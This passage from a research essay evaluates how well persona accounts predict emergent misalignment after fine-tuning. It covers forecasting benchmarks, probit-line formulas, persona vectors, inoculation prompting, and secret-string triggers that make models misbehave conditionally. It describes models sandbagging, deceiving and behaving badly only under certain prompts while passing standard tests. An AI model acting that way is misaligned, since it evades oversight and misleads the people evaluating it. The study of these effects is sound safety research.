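3. Calibrated probability. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events they call 30% likely, about 30% happen. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) estimates the probability that a given dataset will cause a given kind of misalignment in a given model.

4. Numerical law with fitted constants. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, relate how often a trait appears in-domain, on the subject the fine-tuning data covered, to how often it appears out-of-domain, on another subject. They convert both rates with the inverse of the normal distribution, $\Phi^{-1}$, and fit a straight line:

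$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

For instance, with $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, an in-domain rate of 84% implies an out-of-domain rate of about 54%. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from experiments, separately for each pair of subjects.

5. Law with constants derived from theory. General relativity implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and nobody could adjust that number after the eclipse of 1919. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to have an example yet. One would be a derivation of $\beta$ from the contents of the pre-training data. The formula from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues has the right form, but nobody has measured its inputs for a real assistant.

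A success on a high rung supports a persona account only if someone derived the prediction from that account. Li, Dai and colleagues reject the persona explanation. When they prompted a model to adopt an evil persona, distance from the training data no longer predicted which answers would be harmful. Mukherjee and colleagues define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour, so the line they fit would be just as useful if no character lay behind that behaviour.

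### Scoring a forecast

Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that each of five datasets will cause emergent misalignment. Two of the datasets do.

| Dataset | Misalignment? | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 95% |
| B | Yes | 60% | 85% |
| C | No | 70% | 90% |
| D | No | 20% | 70% |
| E | No | 10% | 60% |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better. The first forecaster scores

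$$\frac{0.1^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2}{5} = 0.142$$

and the second scores 0.337.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one. Both forecasters get five of the six such pairs right, missing only B against C, so both have an AUROC of 0.83. A forecaster who can't tell the cases apart would get 0.5.

We should judge these forecasts against a forecaster who always gives the base rate, which is how often the event happens overall. Someone who knew nothing about the individual datasets could say 40% for each one and get a Brier score of 0.24. The first forecaster beats that, but the second does worse, despite ranking the datasets well. This comparison matters even more for rare events. If only 5% of datasets cause misalignment, saying 5% every time gives a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks very good but doesn't help us identify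 which datasets to avoid. A fair comparison would also take the base rate from earlier datasets, since nobody knows in advance that the rate in a new batch will be 40%.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 estimated whether scientific hypotheses would be supported. They ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than a base-rate forecaster's. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 for four Claude models on prediction-market questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, slightly better than the roughly 0.216 a base-rate forecaster would have scored.

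Other baselines can be harder to beat. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models forecast how training runs would develop, and none consistently beat simply repeating the latest value. Choosing the baselines in advance also helps. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) froze its predictions and, for its main tests, required them to beat three simple baselines on two measures.

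The base rate of emergent misalignment can be above zero even when the fine-tuning data is not malicious. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight main questions, but *Position* (2026), a paper that asks for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after fine-tuning on scatological ones. A forecast that some harmful dataset will produce "some misalignment" could therefore come true for reasons unrelated to harm.

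If the forecast is a quantity, such as the percentage of misaligned answers, the usual measure is explained variance, or $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is a measured value, $\hat{y}_i$ is its forecast and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the measured values. Suppose three models have misalignment rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the forecasts are 14%, 20% and 24%. The squared errors sum to 52, whereas forecasting the mean every time would give 200, so $R^2$ is 0.74. Forecasts of 30%, 40% and 50% would have the correct order and spacing, but $R^2$ would be −5.

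A high $R^2$ means much less when it is computed on the same data used to fit the constants. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, criticizes researchers in many fields for assuming that a model that explains data well must also predict well. The remedy is to hold some data out, fit the constants on the rest, and compute $R^2$ on the held-out part.

When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a line to all five of their models together, its $R^2$ was at least 0.9 for each of 14 pairs of subjects. When they left one model out and predicted its results from the other four, the median $R^2$ was still 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. The results for left-out models are the relevant ones for a developer with a new model. For one pair of subjects, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models, so a line fitted to the others would have been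 badly wrong about OLMo.

### The evidence for PSM, sorted by date

Marks and colleagues stated PSM on 23 February 2026. The table sorts their main evidence and two of their untested claims by when the results became available.

| Claim | Result available | Status when PSM appeared |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German does so when told it is Pangolin | 2023 | Known |
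| Internal features for traits such as sarcasm respond to people in text and also alter the Assistant | 2024 | Known |
| Unrequested insecure code causes broad misalignment, and requested insecure code mostly doesn't | 2025 | Known |
| Persona vectors and a "toxic persona" feature control misaligned behaviour | 2025 | Known |
| Adding descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour to pre-training data makes the assistant better or worse behaved | 2026 | Known |
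| Training an assistant to lie about not knowing its instructions makes it more willing to lie | None cited | Predicted |
| Training an assistant to deny having moral status could make it seem to be hiding resentment | None cited | Predicted, tentatively |

Every result that Marks and colleagues cite as support was already known, and the claims that were still open concern only the direction of a change. This is a little unfair to the underlying idea, which dates back to at least 2022. Most of these results came later and could have been predictions if anyone had derived them beforehand. The pre-training result is probably the best candidate, because it follows quite directly from the claim that models learn their characters from text.

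Marks and colleagues also discuss results that seem to contradict PSM. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it was, answered that it wasn't, and then corrected itself. Some meaningless strings of characters make models comply with harmful requests, although no ordinary person would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model is trying to play the Assistant but doing it badly. This explanation is plausible, but it is the kind of secondary hypothesis Lakatos distrusted. It would be more credible if it led to a new prediction, perhaps about which of these failures will disappear as models become more capable.

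Another risk of explaining known results is that they may not be what they seem. Researchers had found that a few good examples could quickly undo emergent misalignment. A persona account can explain this easily, since the helpful character is still available for training to select. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced most of the effect in its own experiments to differences in training response length. With the lengths evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

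### Who saw emergent misalignment coming?

Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, said in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted it. His team had also run a small survey asking people to predict the result without telling them what it was, and the respondents didn't expect it. This evidence is informal, but it counts against anyone who now says the result was obvious from the persona idea.

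The peer review file for the *Nature* paper *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* shows how quickly a surprising result can come to seem obvious. One referee called the result "very surprising". Another first described it as an unexpected generalisation effect, but wrote after the revision that it "isn't surprising" that narrow data can unlearn refusal, since earlier work had found a single internal direction that controls whether models refuse requests.

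Betley and colleagues replied that emergent misalignment was distinct from the loss of refusals, and pointed to their comparison with models fine-tuned to stop refusing, which behaved quite differently. If lost refusals explained emergent misalignment, the two kinds of model should behave alike. The referee's explanation would probably have failed as an advance prediction, even though it sounded reasonable afterwards.

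In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, the slides for a November 2025 seminar, Soligo, Turner and colleagues ask why fine-tuning makes a model broadly bad when the model could just learn to give bad medical advice. They trained narrowly misaligned models by penalising changes in behaviour on other subjects, then compared the narrow and broad solutions. The broad solution reduced training error more for a given size of change to the model, held up better when they disturbed it, and had more effect on the model's predictions of pre-training text.

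These measures could support a persona account, because they suggest that a generally bad character is easier for the model to learn than a strangely specific one. But one slide includes "We don't validate them for prediction" in a list of their limitations. The comparison also needs both solutions, which the team had only after training. To make an advance prediction, someone would have to estimate the measures for a new dataset before fine-tuning and state which solution they expect the model to learn.

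## How well persona accounts predict the effects of training

Three studies from 2026 made predictions of roughly this kind. All three predicted better than chance, and one produced a simple formula. It is less clear that persona accounts explain these results, because much of what made the predictions accurate has little to do with characters.

### From one subject to another

In November 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a formula for predicting how often a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject will give unsafe advice about another. For example, if a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions, the formula is meant to predict how often it will give unsafe advice about home repairs.

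They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on data showing either unsafe advice or sycophancy. The unsafe advice was about medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a beginner skateboarder to start with big flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. The team tested these models on both subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social life. The sycophantic answers agreed with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine, and the tests added finance, security and sport. Another language model judged every answer. The team also varied the training settings, including learning rates across six orders of magnitude, so the same data produced some models that barely showed the trait and others that almost always did.

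Neither rate can go below 0% or above 100%, so a plot of one against the other tends to curve. The probit transform, written $\Phi^{-1}$ in the ladder of predictions, straightens it. It replaces a rate with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so the step from 50% to 84% counts the same as the step from 84% to 98%. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would become infinite. To avoid this, the team treated $k$ unsafe answers out of $n$ as a rate of $(k + 0.5)/(n + 1)$. With $z$ for a transformed rate, the team's straight line becomes

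$$z_{\text{out}} = \alpha + \beta\, z_{\text{in}}$$

The slope $\beta$ from medical advice to DIY advice was 0.63 when the team trained only the first three layers of each model, and 0.37 when it trained only the last three. With an illustrative intercept $\alpha$ of −0.5 for both lines, a rate of 90% on medical advice ($z$ = 1.28) corresponds to a rate on DIY advice of 62% for the first slope (0.63 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.31) and 49% for the second (0.37 × 1.28 − 0.5 = −0.03).

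| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe DIY answers, slope 0.63 | Unsafe DIY answers, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

With equal intercepts, the two lines cross at an in-domain rate of 50%. The lower slope therefore means less spread when the model has learned the trait well and slightly more when it hasn't.

The straight line fits well when training changes the whole model, with a pooled $R^2$ of 0.97 for medicine and DIY. Typical errors were almost the same for unsafe advice (10.1 percentage points) and sycophancy (9.9), even though the median $R^2$ for left-out models was much lower for unsafe advice (0.67) than for sycophancy (0.94). $R^2$ compares the errors with how much the outcomes vary, so it is probably lower for unsafe advice mostly because those rates varied less.

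In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line predicted worse than the left-out model's own average, though nobody would know that average in advance. The most extreme case was OLMo-3-7B on the step from extreme sports to cooking, where $R^2$ was −6.81, although the error was a more moderate 14 points. OLMo was also the exception on the step from sports to medicine, where its slope was much lower than the other models'. The formula can't be used to identify the exception beforehand.

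Predictions that are off by ten points can still distinguish a model that gives unsafe DIY advice 60% of the time from one that does so 20% of the time. A company about to release an assistant probably cares more about the difference between 0.1% and 1%, and these results provide little evidence about whether predictions can distinguish those rates.

The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues rescored about 547,000 answers using the stricter definition of misalignment from Betley and colleagues. The share of bad answers dropped from 25.4% to 4.3%, and the highest in-domain rate dropped from 98% to about 25%. So most of the "unsafe" answers were ordinary bad advice rather than extreme statements such as wanting to enslave humanity. The linear relationship held under the stricter definition, with slopes between 0.56 and 0.70 for medicine and DIY.

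A more basic limit is that the formula requires the in-domain rate of the finished model, so developers can't use it until after fine-tuning. It is useful for predicting one test result from another, but it doesn't predict how training on a dataset will change a model.

### Why it matters which layers change

Developers who want a model to learn something without applying it to other subjects usually restrain the training. They might use low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which restricts the update to a small number of added parameters, or weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. For Qwen2.5-14B, neither changed the slope by more than 0.13 for any subject. These methods reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it.

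Restricting training to the last three layers worked better. For the same model, it lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training every layer. Across all five models, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons.

As the table above shows, a slope isn't quite what a developer cares about, so the team also compared pairs of runs whose in-domain rates were within two points of each other. Late-layer training produced less unsafe advice on other subjects in 63% of these comparisons, with a median difference of 2 points. Where both runs had in-domain rates of at least 50%, it did so in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points. That is larger than any difference in the illustrative table, so either the real intercepts also differ or the slopes differ more for other pairs of subjects.

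Sycophancy showed no such effect. Models were about as sycophantic on new subjects as on the one they had learned from, whichever layers the team trained.

A persona account could explain the effect on unsafe advice if the character is stored in particular layers and training spreads furthest when it reaches them. Mukherjee and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. They built a steering vector for unsafe advice and added it at different depths of Qwen2.5-14B. It produced the most unsafe answers in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. Fine-tuning produced its steepest slopes in the early layers. The trait therefore seems easiest to evoke in different layers from those where training spreads it furthest, and the cause of the depth effect remains unknown.

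### Forecasting before any training

*Alignment Forecasting*, from September 2026, addresses the harder problem of predicting the effects of training from the data alone. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

Ten of the datasets teach a specific failure in a specific field, such as flattery in business advice or made-up statistics in medicine. Six contain ordinary questions and answers on subjects like astronomy. The other sixteen come from two real collections of post-training data, most of them with bad examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

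The researchers measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions. In one, a user suggests putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and one of the four replies praises the user's instinct. Each model answered every question 20 times. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose the bad reply significantly more often after fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning typically causes in that model. Outside the benign datasets, 15% of the cases that met both criteria involved an increase of less than one percentage point.

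For the final test, the researchers held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets. This gave 426 questions in which both the model and the data were new, and the failure emerged in 95 of them, or 22%.

Frontier language models predicted the effects of training poorly when simply asked for a forecast. Each model saw 100 examples from the dataset, a description of the model to be trained and sample test questions. Across 17 forecasters, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. On a version of the test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. Models forecasting the effects of training on themselves did no better, with an AUROC of 0.448.

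A system that splits the problem into four signals did much better:

1. The base rate is how often this failure mode emerged in earlier training runs.
2. The targeted score, from 0 to 100, measures how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure mode.
3. The spillover score is the highest targeted score that the dataset gets for any failure mode.
4. The prior tendency is how often the model already picks the bad reply before fine-tuning.

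To get the two dataset scores, a GPT-5 agent samples roughly 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on what is wrong with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and gives the scores, averaged over five readings. A logistic regression fitted to 2,336 earlier cases then turns the signals into a probability $p$. With $r$ for the base rate, $t$ for the targeted score, $s$ for the spillover score and $b$ for the prior tendency, each in standard deviations from its average, the fitted equation is

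$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,r - 0.50\,t + 2.40\,s - 0.19\,b$$

If all four signals are average, $p$ is 12%. If both dataset scores are one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%. The two dataset scores have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can't separate their effects reliably. The minus sign in front of $t$ therefore isn't good evidence that pushing a model towards deception makes deception less likely.

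On the 426 test questions, this forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. A constant forecast at the 22.3% base rate would have a Brier score of $0.223 \times 0.777 = 0.173$, and one at the 24.6% rate of the earlier cases would score 0.174. The forecaster's Brier score is a little under a quarter lower than either, a moderate improvement.

Much of that improvement didn't require looking at the dataset. Forecasting from each failure mode's base rate alone gives a Brier score of 0.153, and adding the model's prior tendency lowers it to 0.148. By this measure, about half of the gain over a constant forecast comes from knowing which failures are common, and only about a third comes from reading the dataset. That third still matters to developers, because the base rate is the same for every dataset. Among cases that share a failure mode, AUROC was 0.50 for the base rate alone,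 0.70 with the model's prior tendency added, and 0.80 with the dataset added as well.

The system is weaker at distinguishing between models. Three of its four signals are the same whichever model the developer plans to train, and the fourth has little weight. *Alignment Forecasting* therefore describes the system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. Yet up to 40% of the variation in the training cases, including noise, came from the particular combination of model and dataset.

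### Removing the bad examples

A forecast is more useful if it also helps developers clean the data. The same researchers mixed 500 harmless examples with 250 sycophantic ones and 250 in which the assistant sandbagged on coding tasks, then asked a language model to pick out the bad ones. Adding the forecaster's findings to the prompt raised the share of sandbagging examples it caught from 2% to 21%, which still left most of them undetected. Some of that gain came from the prompt's wording, since a more neutral prompt without the forecast caught 9%.

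They then filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real training dataset that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter, and the system removed 244. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered data added the least misalignment in all four models tested, with one tie, but the effects were very small. For GPT-4.1, filtering reduced the average added misalignment from 1.28 percentage points to 1.17, while deleting 244 conversations at random reduced it more, to 0.73. For Qwen3.5-4B, filtering was clearly better than random deletion. When the researchers added sycophantic examples to make up 10% of the data, filtering cut the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another, so the method seems to help when there is something substantial to remove.

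The results also depend on the multiple-choice format, and picking a bad reply from a list is only a proxy for writing one in conversation. The researchers therefore also used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI holds long conversations with a model and another rates how concerning the model's behaviour is from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered conversations and 2.91 after training on the filtered ones. The last two scores are too close to tell apart. All these results come from supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and companies also train their models in other ways and on far more data.

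### Looking inside the model

A persona account suggests judging a dataset more directly, by measuring its effect on the model's internal directions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues, in their 2025 work on persona vectors, proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. They had found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a vector and how much the model then shows the corresponding trait. They also found that training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined towards evil, an effect that someone reading the problems could easily miss.

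Liu (2026), in *may research note*, applied persona vectors to the related question of which other values a model will respect more if developers train it to respect one. AI companies publish long documents describing how their models should behave, but they can't list every desirable value, so they rely on training on the listed values to carry over to others.

Liu chose nine rules from such documents, including "don't tell white lies", "don't use stereotypes" and "don't affirm delusions". For each rule, a program wrote situations in which following it conflicted with some other value, such as the user's autonomy. Liu then trained a copy of a small model, OLMo-2-7B, to prefer the answers that followed the rule, and tested every copy on all nine rules. Let $a_{ij}$ be how often the copy trained on rule $i$ follows rule $j$, and $a_{0j}$ how often the original model does. The effect of one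 rule on another is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} - a_{0j}}{1 - a_{0j}}$$

If the original model avoids white lies 40% of the time, and a copy trained against stereotypes does so 55% of the time, $M$ is $0.15/0.60$, or 0.25. The copy has closed a quarter of the gap to perfect behaviour.

To predict these effects, Liu extracted a persona vector for each rule and measured how closely each pair of vectors pointed in the same direction. Across the 72 pairs of different rules, the rank correlation between this similarity and the measured effects was about 0.32. Perfect prediction is impossible because training is noisy. The measured effects correlated at about 0.8 with those from repeats on different splits of the data, and at about 0.63 with those from a different model trained on the same rules, which Liu treats as a realistic ceiling.

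The vectors' correlation is about half the ceiling. In shared variation, the square of the correlation, the gap is larger, at about 10% against 40%. The estimate is also quite uncertain. The plausible range for the correlation would be about 0.1 to 0.5 if the 72 pairs were independent, but each rule appears in 16 of them, so the range is probably wider. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable with this method, because the similarity of two vectors is the same in both directions. Training against white lies might greatly reduce stereotyping while training against stereotypes does little to reduce white lies, and a single similarity score can't predict both.

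Liu also used sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to measure how similar the rules were as written. The persona vectors predicted the effects of training significantly better than this measure did. This suggests that the model's activations contain information about how values go together that isn't apparent from the wording of the rules. The best vectors came from prompts that set one value against another, though Liu acknowledges that this may have helped partly because the tests used the same kind of prompt.

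### How much credit goes to the persona account

On the ladder of predictions, the three studies are on different rungs.

| Prediction | Rung | Accuracy | Contribution of the persona idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far a trait spreads to another subject (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 4, numerical law with fitted constants | Typical error of 10 points for a new model | The choice of what to measure |
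| Whether a dataset will cause a failure (*Alignment Forecasting*) | 3, calibrated probability | Brier score of 0.134, against 0.174 for a constant forecast | One of the four signals |
| Which values training will raise together (Liu) | 2, ranking of cases | Correlation of 0.32, against a ceiling of 0.63 | The vectors |

The table leaves out the effect of layer depth because the team discovered it instead of predicting it. Anyone could now use it to predict the direction of a change in a new model, which would be a prediction on the first rung.

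The persona idea contributed least to the prediction on the highest rung. Mukherjee and colleagues took their formula from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which tested more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. After a probit transform, a classifier's accuracy on new images was very nearly a linear function of its accuracy on images like those it had learned from. For one standard set of small photographs and a close imitation of it, $R^2$ was 0.997 across 1,060 models. The line stayed the same when the team changed the architecture, the amount of data or the length of training. Some of the classifiers were simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which label an image by finding similar ones and have no character.

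Mania and Sra (2020) had already offered an explanation in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* Suppose three classifiers get 60%, 70% and 80% of the original images right, and each better classifier gets right everything the worse one did, which is close to true in practice. Each step up then adds a block of correctly labelled images, and the two blocks are the same size. If the new images aren't too different from the originals, each block grows or shrinks only moderately, so the two steps stay similar and the three points lie close to a line. With a shift as large as the one between two versions of ImageNet, a well-known photo collection, the middle classifier can be at most 5.5 points off the line. In an example where the classifiers make their mistakes independently, it is 16 points off.

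The same reasoning could apply to bad advice. Suppose a model that has learned more of the trait gives unsafe answers to nearly all the questions that a less thoroughly trained model answers unsafely, plus some others. The rates should then fall near a line, whether or not a character produces the answers. This is a conjecture, but researchers could check it with answers they already have.

The depth effect isn't specific to personas either. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to answer reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, a task that gives the model no obvious character to adopt. When they tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages, training the early layers again gave steeper slopes than training the late ones.

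Such lines can also fail for image classifiers. Miller and colleagues found that classifiers with 95% accuracy on tissue samples from familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% to 95% accuracy on samples from a new one. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation stays curved even after the probit transform when the data contain spurious correlations (features that go along with the right answer but aren't the reason for it). A persona account doesn't predict either the line or these exceptions.

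On a persona account, if training had simply made the Assistant a reckless character, we might expect it to be about as reckless with power tools as with medicine. A line relating the two would have a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0. Sycophancy roughly fit this pattern, but unsafe advice usually spread less. A persona account can explain the smaller spread by saying that the training data suggested someone reckless mainly about medicine, but that explanation fits any slope.

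*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. Low-rank fine-tuning moved the model's activations towards a misaligned persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. In the Carnegie Mellon study, the two methods gave nearly the same slopes. The studies used different models and data, so their findings don't contradict each other, but they raise the possibility that a trait can spread between subjects without much movement along a persona direction.

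The persona idea played a larger part in the forecaster, whose designers included the spillover score because earlier work had linked emergent misalignment to a broadly misaligned persona. They cite *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI research that identified the "toxic persona" feature. If data that are bad in one way make the whole character worse, a dataset's single worst tendency should predict how many different failures it causes. It did, with a correlation of 0.79. Because the idea came before the test on new models and datasets, this is better evidence than an explanation of known results.

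But removing the spillover score slightly improved the forecasts, raising AUROC from 0.797 to 0.809 and lowering the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.132. The targeted score contains almost the same information, and AUROC fell only when both were removed, to 0.736. The forecasts clearly depend on a measure of how bad the data are, but it's unclear whether they depend on the idea of a character. Gemini gave each dataset a separate score for whether it teaches "a coherent misaligned *character*", and the forecaster uses only the score for coherence. Gemini's instructions also included the claim that research had linked broad misalignment to such features, so the persona hypothesis may have influenced all of the scores, which makes its contribution hard to isolate.

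Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used persona features more directly in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They identified features that controlled misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for text that activated those features. Many of the documents they found were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did.

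PSM can explain this fairly naturally, because it treats a training text as evidence about the character the text portrays, whether that is a villain in a story or the Assistant giving an answer. Yet Marks and colleagues also cite the finding that descriptions of badly behaved AI in pre-training data make the later assistant worse. To predict such cases, PSM would have to specify when a document about someone else changes the Assistant.

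Liu's result gives the persona account its most direct support, even though the result is on the lowest of the three rungs. The vectors come from the same method that researchers use to find personas, Liu fitted no constants to the measured effects, and a reasonable alternative did worse. But the result doesn't require characters in the full sense, because two values could share an internal direction if they call for similar actions, without belonging to any imagined person.

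None of the three studies tests whether training selects a different character, as PSM claims, or damages the model's ability to represent characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning does both, shifting the Assistant towards darker character types and making the model worse at keeping different characters apart. Either change could raise the rate of bad answers on many subjects at once, which is most of what the three studies measure.

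A sharper test would keep the in-domain rate fixed and vary what the data imply about character. Researchers could write two sets of unsafe medical answers, one that sounds well-meaning but ignorant of medicine and one that sounds indifferent to whether the patient gets hurt. They could train a model on each set until both gave unsafe medical answers equally often, then ask them for advice about friends and family. A persona account predicts that the indifferent model will recommend lying and manipulation more often. If both models recommended them equally often, taking character into account would not improve the prediction.

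## Guidance for interventions

People can forecast an outcome accurately without knowing how to change it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but nobody can stop the storm by holding the needle in place. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) defends an account of explanation based on this difference. In this account, a successful explanation shows how one thing depends on another, so people can work out what would happen to the first if they changed the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001) describes the closely related idea that causes are handles for manipulating their effects.

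A theory guides interventions when it predicts what will change if a developer sets a particular variable differently. For a persona account, the variable could be the instruction attached to the training examples, the strength of a persona direction inside the network, or the stories about AI in the pre-training data. Mukherjee and colleagues' line between two test results relates bad medical advice to bad DIY advice, but it doesn't show how to reduce either.

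A method can also work without any guidance from theory. Developers may find it by trial and error, as Mukherjee and colleagues did when they compared layers and discovered that training only the late ones limits the spread of unsafe advice. They may also explain it only after it works. To provide guidance, a theory must identify the method before anyone has tried it. The theory deserves more credit if it also predicted the size of the effect and the side effects, and less if a rival explanation would have led to the same method.

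Early stopping seems to have been found by trial. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and describes models that mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping training once they had mastered the task avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. PSM gives no reason to expect this order. If every example is evidence about the Assistant's character, the character should start to change at once, and under Bayes' rule a few examples can be enough to change it.

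### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is the best-known method with a persona explanation, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. In 2025, Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in three datasets. One contained insecure code, another answers that cheat on their tests, and the third odd tastes in the arts, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment with all three datasets, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each.

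The instruction had to describe the behaviour. A similar instruction that called the model a writer of code, without mentioning errors, didn't help. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a secret string. An instruction that mentioned evil behaviour after "an unusual token" largely disabled this trigger, so the developer didn't need to know the string.

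Tan and colleagues offer an alternative to the persona explanation, that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. They also tested part of this alternative by teaching a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then training it on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, but "You are Alice" was much weaker against capitals, and neither explanation accounts for the difference.

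Both explanations support asking for the unwanted behaviour, so the success of inoculation doesn't favour either. PSM also came after the 2025 results. Betley and colleagues had already suggested that models respond to the intent behind an answer, so the persona idea may have helped people find the method. But it didn't supply the details. Instructions that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil, and inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it worse at learning capitals, for reasons nobody has explained.

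The most serious side effect is that inoculated models can pass the usual tests and still behave badly under other instructions. Tan and colleagues noticed this with instructions about writing code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that even harmless instructions unrelated to code can have this effect. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence, then tested it under several new system prompts (instructions given before the conversation). The model gave misaligned answers when the prompt called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI", and even when the prompt called it direct and honest, at rates of up to 31%. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code.

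The same team revisited the comparison with requested insecure code, which had been some of the best evidence for PSM. GPT-4.1 trained on that data still answered the standard questions well. But when the team added a note about preparing materials for a class, which resembled the training requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. If requesting insecure code removes the suggestion of malice, a classroom setting shouldn't bring out a malicious character. The GPT-4.1 result therefore counts against the persona explanation, at least in its simple form.

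Some triggers are stranger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When they asked for the model's name in that format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven gave that name at most 1% of the time. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led models to give the name at substantial rates.

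A persona account explains why the original instruction revives the trait, since that instruction prompts the model to play the character again. Neither this account nor Tan and colleagues' explanation gives a reason to expect the opposite instruction to revive the trait too. A developer who relied on either would have tested the wrong prompts. The size of the leak is just as hard to derive, because with a different inoculation instruction for the same dataset, the trait leaked only under prompts worded very similarly to that instruction.

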